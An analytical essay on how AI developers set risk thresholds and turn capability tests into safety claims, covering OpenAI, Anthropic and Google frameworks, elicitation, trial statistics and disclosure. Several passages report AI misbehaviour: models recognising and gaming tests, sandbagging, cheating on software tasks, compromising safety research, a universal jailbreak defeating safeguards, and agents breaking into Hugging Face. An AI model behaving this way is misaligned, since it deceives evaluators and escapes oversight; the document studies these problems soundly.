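A developer also has to decide when a model needs testing at all. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further tests. A week later Google released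 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Even if that is wrong, a score that more than doubles seems material in any ordinary sense of the word. If a developer can reuse an older model's verdict, the wording of the threshold hardly matters, because nobody has checked the new model against it.

### Twelve frameworks scored

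OpenAI and Anthropic write more precisely than most of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. With each score they published the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

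Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%. Companies have the most room to improve in governance, where the median is 20% and combining the best existing practices would score 75%. In risk analysis, the area that includes thresholds, even the best combination would score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to invent methods for analysing AI risks.

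Their ideal is a pair of measurable conditions. If an indicator of risk passes one level, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach another, and the company pauses if it can't meet that level. Both levels should rest on a stated limit on how much harm, at what probability, the company will accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating such a limit. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

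Vague commitments make a company's decisions hard to predict because they are consistent with opposite decisions. Most of the frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development, and they often don't make clear who has the final say. A company that promises to consider a pause can decide to continue development without breaking its promise. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could fall together. Others promise to develop safeguards later, so outsiders have nothing to assess until the danger is close.

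The researchers write that low scores may be natural for a young field compared with industries that have had decades of practice, and that some discretion may be sensible while the technical questions remain open. They conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own practice than for helping others hold them to account. They also acknowledge that scoring takes judgement, that they checked whether a commitment was present but not how good it was, and that a company may not act in line with what it has written.

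The percentages are therefore a rough guide. Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't measure how close the company is to being safe, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The finding about wording is more reliable, because anyone can count the places in a framework where the company promises only to consider something.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what one row of the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without a safeguard the framework required at that level, and so of breaking a California law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

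The safeguard concerned misalignment, such as a model deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The framework lists its thresholds in a table, with columns for the ability, the associated risk and the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. A condition does appear in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its restrictions could undermine the company's oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry through a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction.

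OpenAI applied the condition in the risk column to the safeguards column too. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that the safeguard applied regardless of autonomy. It said it had meant the safeguard to apply only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions. On that reading, OpenAI had nothing to implement, because it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026) reported the replies in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law asks for so little, mainly that a company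 choose its own plan and be honest about it.

The Midas Project has the better case on the text alone, because the safeguards listed for a High model include no exception. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, though, because a safeguard normally addresses a risk, and the misalignment risk in that row depends on autonomy. A separate table, on abilities that OpenAI is still researching, doesn't resolve the disagreement. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any field, which could apply to every High model or only to autonomous ones.

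An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI complied just by choosing a reading. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach. It wrote in the card that it monitored its own staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. But an outsider would still have to know whether internal use was "large-scale" and whether OpenAI had other, unpublished protections. In the framework, OpenAI gives examples of suitable safeguards but warns against treating them as a definitive checklist, and its own committee decides whether safeguards suffice.

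On OpenAI's reading, compliance depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that it had not shown any on "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts agreed. Yet OpenAI wrote in the card that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability. The other evidence on autonomy is mixed, and taken together, all the evidence is compatible with either compliance or breach. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Irregular, a security company, reported that the model solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

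OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It assumed that the model had the cybersecurity capability because it could not rule this out. But it assumed that the model lacked the autonomy capability, which it could measure less well, because it had seen no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the safeguard would probably have been required on either reading.

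The timing of the explanation weakens it further. A developer would have published the same explanation at that point whether it had always meant the narrower rule or had just found the broader one inconvenient. Outsiders could have given the explanation much more weight if OpenAI had published it months earlier, before the company had a model the rule might apply to.

The question returned in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and reportedly worked on their own for days. A second article by Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Johnston asking "where are the safeguards now", since these models clearly had the autonomy that OpenAI had made the condition for them. Johnston's point is strong for the July models, but it doesn't show that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability. According to Constantin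 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

### When the threshold changes

When a developer rewrites its policy, the same assurance can come to mean something different. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, which was then the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Under the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. A model that could do the work of every junior researcher would have crossed the threshold in January 2026, but Anthropic could truthfully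 have said in September that the same model was below it.

Smaller revisions have also affected the meaning. In February, Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double that rate. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of improvement. In the policy's example, developers normally gain a factor of 3 a year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms, so ordinary progress is a factor of 9 a year. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

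In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress from slowing. Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have slowed to half its normal rate, from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, and that the tools bring it back to 9. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case the trend might simply continue. That is a sensible reading of the danger, but it means that "below the threshold" is compatible with AI contributing half of all progress in the field, which few readers would guess.

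Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons. In March 2025 it added one for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and the current test is whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist. A model might help a weapons team a great deal without replacing the specialist it lacks. Anthropic gave this threat an uncertain "low" rating in February, before the May revision, and reached its verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, after it. A reader would need to compare the two definitions before treating the September verdict as an update of the February rating.

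The most important change in 2026 was to what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace. Crossing the research threshold still requires Anthropic to obtain an outside review if its risk report is heavily redacted, and to delay if it clearly leads its rivals and can't show that catastrophic risk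 is contained.

A developer may be more honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold when the consequence is weaker. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. In cheap-talk terms, the threat of a pause increased the developer's bias, since admitting that a model had crossed the threshold could have meant losing the lead. Anthropic now loses less by admitting it, so a denial is somewhat more believable, but outsiders can rely less on what the company will do after an admission. A strict consequence works best when someone other than the developer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

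Developers also have good reasons to revise thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, of 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later, the company concluded that models with this ability, at the level it had set, did not need those safeguards. It had also promised a sixfold safety margin between its tests and the next danger level, then found that the science could not support such an exact figure, and admitted that it had not designed some of its tests to establish a margin. If it had kept the original text, it would have continued to make precise statements about the wrong things. OpenAI similarly dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions.

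Outsiders need the old text to tell whether a developer revised a commitment because it learned something or because it was retreating from it. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without clear justification, and argue that observers can't easily tell the difference without change logs and stated reasons. Anthropic does fairly well here. It keeps every version since 2023 online, lists the changes, and for most of its recent minor revisions publishes a redline, a copy that marks each altered word. Anthropic wrote on its website that the April changes did not significantly alter the substance, but wrote in the policy's changelog that the new definition of the research threshold involved "some substantive changes". Readers can use the redline to decide which description is fairer.

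Anthropic lists no redline for version 3.0 of its policy, the revision that changed the most. It was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have marked nearly every word, and the company published an essay on its reasons instead. An essay can explain why the policy changed, but it won't show whether an earlier verdict would have come out differently. When companies change an accounting method, they often restate the previous year's figures so that investors can compare the two years. Similarly, after each revision, a developer could give its verdict on one new model under both the old threshold and the new one.

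## How test results become a safety claim

After setting a threshold, a developer needs evidence about which side of it a model falls on. It can't test a dangerous ability by letting the model help someone build a weapon, so it sets tasks that stand in for that ability. Many of these are rule-out tests, in which the developer treats failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic explained in its 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a model failing most of a varied set of hard research tasks is unlikely to speed up AI research greatly, but that success would not prove that it could.

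The argument works only if a model with the dangerous ability would pass the test. Suppose a harmless model always fails. If a dangerous model would fail 5% of the time, a harmless model is 20 times as likely to fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the model is harmless. If a dangerous model would fail half the time because the testers set it up clumsily, the ratio drops to 2. The developer would report the same failure in both cases.

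### Choosing a stand-in

A good rule-out test is easier than the real activity. RE-Bench, for example, is a set of seven machine-learning problems from METR that each take a skilled person several hours. Real research lasts far longer and covers many more skills, so a model that does badly on RE-Bench probably can't run a research programme.

Biology is harder to test because the real activity happens in a laboratory. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI hypothesises that a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, or know-how picked up by doing the work. It therefore asks models to find out why experiments went wrong. If the hypothesis is wrong, the answers are weak evidence about the danger. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that most experts it surveyed thought tacit knowledge was important, but some thought the barrier might be overstated.

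Anthropic also ran a trial that imitated the threat more closely. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. Outside experts graded the plans. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average score was 27% without the model and 57% with it, about 2.1 times as high. Anthropic had decided that an improvement of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable, and that five times would mean significant additional risk. The trial could not have shown a fivefold improvement over 27%, because scores could not exceed 100%. It could have shown an improvement of more than 2.8 times, which would have required an average above about 76% with the model.

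Even a well-chosen set of tasks covers only part of an ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that it would need to undermine human control. The reviewers countered that the awareness tests were narrow and that the stealth tests overlapped more than a reader would expect from their number. Their more basic objection was that Google DeepMind had inferred the absence of an ability from behaviour on particular tasks.

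### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. They can give it tools, improve the prompts, let it reason at length, allow several attempts or train it further on similar tasks. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak, so the resulting errors mostly overstate safety.

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He mainly complained that the companies rarely explained why their results, which often looked strong, showed that a model was safe. He also argued that they were underestimating what their models could do. He said he had cherry-picked his examples because the companies published too little for a systematic check. The best-known examples involve Meta, Google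 and Anthropic, and the original documents support them to different degrees.

In the Meta example, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on Meta's tests rose from 5% to 100%. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) had given models short programs containing a security flaw and asked for an input that would trigger it. The models had to answer in a fixed format without showing any reasoning. They did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt this kind of hacking.

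Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran the tests with a better setup. Their figures for the tests on buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of tools and room to reason.

| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Average score (maximum 1.00) |
|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.05 |
| Meta's prompt, rerun, one attempt | 0.02 |
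| Meta's prompt, best of 20 attempts | 0.20 |
| Tools and room to reason, one attempt | 0.71 |
| Tools and room to reason, best of 10 attempts | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came from letting the model work as a human researcher would. A small change in wording could also have a large effect. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling a smaller Google model that it had to find and exploit a flaw, its score on these tests rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

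The researchers also found an error that inflated scores. In a second group of tests, some programs had an accidental shortcut that made them easy to crash. GPT-4 Turbo's best score there fell from 0.76 to 0.55 once the shortcut was removed. The researchers also thought that models needed substantial progress before they would make a real difference to a working security researcher. Meta's conclusion may therefore have been correct in 2024, but the 5% score was very poor evidence for it.

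In the Google example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 means matching a good human solution. According to Stein-Perlman, Google first reported a score of about 0.15 from single attempts, then about 0.72 after allowing several attempts. In the version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) updated on 9 May, Google reports 0.73 and explains that it recalculated the figure using METR's method. The card's text still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance, and Google did not change its conclusion that the model had not reached the threshold.

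If a verdict stays the same when the score rises nearly fivefold, there may have been a comfortable margin, or the score may never have had much influence on the verdict. Readers of the May card couldn't tell which. Google later explained that it had set its warning level above human performance because RE-Bench tasks are short and need little context. That is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Google had published it before the score rose.

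The Anthropic example is the least clear. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.24 and its predecessor at 0.21, while METR had earlier scored that same predecessor at 0.51, according to Stein-Perlman. The two organisations' scores for the predecessor differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic wrote in the card that differences in its internal infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's, so some of the gap may come from how each organisation ran and scored the tasks. But Anthropic was using these tests to show that its model fell short, and it did not explain why METR's higher published score for the weaker, earlier model was no cause for concern.

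### What repeated attempts can show

The number of attempts affects a result in two ways. The first is simple chance. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, so a developer could honestly report either figure. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a developer could probably raise a 10% success rate substantially with little effort. Stein-Perlman points out that by 2025 Anthropic gave models one attempt on its AI research tasks.

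The right figure depends on how easily someone can spot a failed attempt and try again. In many hacking tasks, an attacker can see whether the target crashed and easily discard the failures, so the 65% is closer to the real danger. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work. A model trying to deceive its overseers might get only one attempt before someone notices, which makes the 10% more relevant.

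The second effect is on which success rates a run of failures can rule out. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all 50 trials on 8 of its 11 tests of situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about the system the model is running in. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. At the usual 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only rates above about 5.8%. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three, which puts it at about 3/n after n failures and no successes, or 6% here.

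A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 50 trials about 60% of the time, but someone who ran it 1,000 times would expect ten successes. A 1% success rate is harmless for most tasks. But if an ability would be used at a very large scale, a developer needs far more than 50 trials to claim that the model lacks it.

Chance also matters when the model succeeds occasionally. Anthropic set a threshold of 20% on one programming task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%. Anthropic described this as below the threshold but close to it. A model whose true success rate was exactly 20% would succeed in 4 or fewer of 30 trials about a quarter of the time.

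### Why failure needs a margin

Running more trials reduces the effect of chance but doesn't improve elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has succeeded. A model that fails a task today might succeed next month with a better prompt or more training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI ability, makes the related criticism that published claims about a model's ability, when they don't describe the elicitation, are really claims about one testing configuration.

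METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and found that it did not outperform the best public model METR had tested. METR added that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's abilities, a caveat that few release documents state so plainly.

Failing a test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability when the model is a long way from success. This is why we can say that a pocket calculator can't plan a cyberattack. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore asks developers who claim a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability to show a large margin of safety, since later improvements may make the model more capable than it was on release. The margin has to be larger than the improvement that better elicitation could plausibly bring. On Meta's tests, that improvement covered almost the whole scale.

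Google leaves a margin by setting warning levels well below its thresholds. Anthropic used two cutoffs in one long virology test. A score below 50% would rule the dangerous ability out, a score above 80% would rule it in, and anything between required more evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, so the result was inconclusive. Anthropic still concluded from all its evidence that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. A reader who saw only that phrase would not know that one of the tests was inconclusive.

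Developers can also give outsiders evidence about how they elicited the model's abilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), written for claims that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, recommends documenting the process and having independent reviewers examine the report and the transcripts of individual runs. It also recommends fine-tuning the model, or training it further on examples of the task. If the model still fails, poor prompting is a less likely explanation. Fine-tuning can also miss hidden abilities, so the template recommends conservative thresholds.

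How much under-elicitation matters depends on the threat. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that, for misuse, testers only need to find the abilities that human users could draw out. This is hard because users far outnumber testers, but a developer can get closer with more effort. A model acting against its developer might use abilities that no human tester had found.

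### From seven biology scores to one rating

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, addresses some of the complaints from 2025. For each biology test, OpenAI gives an indicative threshold, says where it came from and describes the human experts it used for comparison. It also plots results against the amount of reasoning a model does, instead of giving a single score. Four of the seven tests concern the High level and three concern the Critical level.

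| Test | Level | Indicative threshold | Best score in the GPT-5.6 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | High | 31% | 55.5% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | High | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | High | 80% | 84.1% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | High | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| Predicting which variants of a virus shell will work | Critical | 0.600 | 0.529 |
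| Picking out proteins that bind to a target | Critical | 30% | Below 30% |
| Designing DNA sequences | Critical | Beating a free tool 90% of the time | Below 90% |

OpenAI counted the models' results as above the threshold on three of the four High tests and, as a precaution, decided to treat the models as High. It counted none of the results on the three Critical tests as above the threshold and concluded that it did not need to treat the models as Critical.

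The count of three is less certain than it looks. On the virology test, the model scored far above the threshold, which was roughly the score reached by the best fifth of 36 virologists. On the tacit-knowledge test, its lead of 4.1 percentage points equals about two and a half questions out of 60, which could easily be due to luck. That score also counts every refusal as a correct answer. This is cautious, since someone might get around the refusals, but the result then depends partly on the assumption that the model would have answered correctly. The thresholds are uncertain too. OpenAI based the one for the unpublished protocols on the scores of 12 scientists, so two or three people's scores largely determined it.

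If the tacit-knowledge result had been just below 80%, only two of the four results would have been above their thresholds. OpenAI doesn't say what rating it would then have given. It rated the model High with three of four results above the threshold, and not Critical with none of three. Those ratings are consistent with a rule that one result above the threshold is enough, with a majority rule, and with no rule. The two rules would give different ratings if a future model exceeded one of the three Critical thresholds. OpenAI also considered outside tests and experiments with people, and its framework calls for an overall judgement.

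OpenAI's ratings don't seem to depend on test scores alone. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the experts on three biology tests in 2025 and did so well on a fourth that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation. OpenAI still rated o3 below High, describing it as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. GPT-5.6 fell short on one of its four tests but was rated High. The tests and comparisons may have changed, but the more important change seems to be in the burden of proof. OpenAI used to need evidence that a model had the ability before rating it High, but by 2026 it needed evidence that a model lacked the ability before rating it lower.

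For Critical, the burden of proof is still reversed. OpenAI says in the card that its tests give "a lower bound for potential capabilities", since other prompts, more training or longer runs could bring out more. The tests can therefore provide good evidence that a model has reached a level, but much weaker evidence that it hasn't. A score of 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600 leaves a modest margin, though it is somewhat reassuring that the previous model scored almost the same, 0.528.

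The three Critical tests also don't cover the whole definition of Critical. They all measure biological design, which OpenAI considers an important bottleneck for new threats. But a model would also be Critical if it could complete the whole process of making a known threat without human help, which requires no new design. The outside evidence is mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, found that GPT-5.6 could plan and carry out a long scientific task on a computer and could substantially help some actors, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. It also found important weaknesses in the model's judgement. This doesn't show that OpenAI's rating was wrong, but a result of "0 of 3" is too narrow to establish on its own that the model is "not Critical".

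The developer then decides which findings go at the top of the document. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, gives an example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding beneath a reassuring headline. Simula's researchers found similar worsening in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some other respects.

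### When tests stop distinguishing models

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI suspects that the tacit-knowledge and unpublished-protocols tests are saturated, since GPT-5.6 scored slightly below the older GPT-5.5 on both. These tests produced two of the three results above the High thresholds. They can still support a High rating, because one would expect a dangerous model to score high. But they can't show whether GPT-5.6 is more dangerous than GPT-5.5, or by how much.

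Saturation weakens denials more, because once every new model passes a rule-out test, the developer can no longer use it to rule anything out. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic said that LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory questions, was saturated and no longer valid for this purpose. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic did not repeat the warning in its next card and said only that its models were below the threshold.

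Tests quickly become too easy for new models. RE-Bench was the subject of two of the disputes in 2025, and a year later models could pass nearly all of it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses pass-or-fail scores from METR's runs, lists a success rate of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6. Partly for this reason, OpenAI replaced most of its tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-5.6.

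New tests give scores room to rise again, but developers have less experience interpreting them. For two of the Critical biology tests, OpenAI set the thresholds by surveying 20 outside experts and consulting its own. In the protein test, one candidate in five is correct, so random guessing would score 20%, and the warning level is 30%. OpenAI hypothesizes that errors compound over the many steps of a biological project, so what is possible would change most once the success rate at each step is relatively high. That is plausible, but nobody has yet seen whether models that score above 30% are more dangerous. Replacing tests frequently also makes it hard for outsiders to compare one card with the next, and identically worded assurances may rest on entirely different tests.

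### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, or try to work out what the grader wants. OpenAI calls this metagaming and compares an affected test to one whose answers the model saw in training. In a set of alignment tests, OpenAI used another model to search for signs of metagaming in GPT-5.6's written reasoning, and found more than in GPT-5.5's.

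Test recognition is a bigger problem for claims about behaviour than for claims about ability. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave badly in use. A model would have to fail on purpose to distort a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.6 an incentive to answer questions wrongly, and its accuracy did not drop, which is useful evidence against the simplest kind of sandbagging. But the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case were right that a developer who argues a model is safe because it lacks an ability has to address sandbagging, and fine-tuning the model on the task is one of the few ways to do that.

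Measures of test recognition are hard to interpret. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often or just mention them less often. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, the model was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples, so a model that recognises a test can't always work out how to pass it. The UK AI Security Institute found signs of recognition in 3.2% of samples in one sabotage test and 9% in another, and advised caution about how well the low sabotage rates it found would hold in real use. METR had a different problem with the same model, which cheated so often on software tasks that METR did not consider its measurement robust.

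In one promising remedy, OpenAI takes past conversations with real users, has the new model write its own final reply to each, and examines the results. The model showed very little metagaming in these simulations, presumably because the conversations are real. The method works well for measuring ordinary behaviour, such as how often a model gives unsafe advice, but it is less useful for the weapons thresholds because very few users ask for the kind of help those thresholds describe.

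### From "it cannot" to "our safeguards suffice"

If models kept improving, developers would eventually be unable to argue that their systems were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with this argument and later have to argue that the abilities would not cause unacceptable harm, by which time the stakes would be higher. For biology, the change came in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their strongest models might have dangerous abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a High rating to the smaller, cheaper members of a model family for the first time.

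A safety claim needs more evidence than a low score on a dangerous task. The model may not know the answer, or it may have refused to give it, and a refusal protects people only until someone gets around it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends that developers publish results both with and without safeguards. The result without safeguards shows how dangerous the model would be if they failed, and the difference between the two results shows how much depends on them.

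The GPT-5.6 card has some evidence of this kind. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and measured how many hacking tasks the model completed with it. The model completed 83.0% with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. The fall from 83% to 10% is good evidence that the safeguards have some effect. The fall from 10% to zero is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had already seen the attack. It shows that the company could fix a known weakness, but we can infer less from it about weaknesses the company hasn't found.

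Other results cover separate layers of protection. On biology prompts that OpenAI classed as severe, the largest GPT-5.6 model itself gave a safe answer 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. But it was less likely than GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless questions, which matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on safety. A separate monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI built these examples to be difficult, so the share of real misuse the system catches may be higher or lower.

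Whether 94.8% is enough depends on what an attacker needs. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of dangerous requests at random. An attacker who needs a single answer and can ask 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it, while one who needs 20 different answers in a row without being caught has practically no chance. OpenAI relies on the second case, arguing that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would stop them even if one answer got through.

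This argument is sensible as long as the misses are independent. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption, because what defeats the monitor once will probably defeat it again, so developers put a lot of effort into looking for universal jailbreaks. Besides running its automated search, OpenAI had four private organisations test the safeguards for more than a month. The testers had more information about the system than a real attacker would. OpenAI reports that it addressed all their findings before launch. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing and expects to find more.

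Scale alone is a poor measure of a search for jailbreaks. By the rule of three, which applies to hours as well as attempts, testers who find nothing in 3,000 hours can be fairly confident that similar people would find fewer than one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. But a thousand users reach 1,000 hours after one hour each. A more useful report would include how long skilled testers needed to find each weakness, how much of the model's ability survived the jailbreak, and whether the time grew after each round of repairs. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and costly to find. "Sufficient" therefore has to mean that finding and using one takes longer than OpenAI needs to notice and respond. Showing this requires evidence about detection after release as well as tests before it.

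Safeguards on a product also do nothing if someone steals the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. A thief could run the model without monitoring and train away its refusals. To judge a claim that safeguards suffice, outsiders would want to know which kinds of attacker the company can keep out and who has tested its defences. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists access controls, monitoring and dedicated security teams in general terms, but gives no test results.

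## What missing results and missing documents tell

OpenAI published no test results on the security of GPT-5.6's weights. The results may have been bad, OpenAI may not have run the tests, or it may have good results that would still help a thief if published. Outsiders have to choose among such explanations whenever a developer leaves something out, and economists have worked out when they should assume the worst.

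### When silence means bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who can keep quiet about a product but can't lie about it. Unlike in cheap talk, a buyer can believe whatever the seller reports.

Suppose each developer has a test result that measures the safety of its model from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. If readers know nothing about a silent developer, they might assume its result is 50, the average. Every developer with a result above 50 then does better by publishing. The developers still silent have results below 50, which average 25. Once readers realize this, they assume a silent developer's result is 25, so developers between 25 and 50 publish too. Readers then lower their assumption to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unraveling,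 continues until only the developers with the worst results have no reason to publish.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one. If reporting is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman is hiding something very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything, even if no law requires it.

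If this argument worked for AI, any developer with a respectable result would publish it, and system cards would have few gaps. But it makes the strong assumptions that publishing has no downside for the developer, that readers know a result exists, and that they are suspicious enough when they don't see it.

### When readers don't know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. In his model, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

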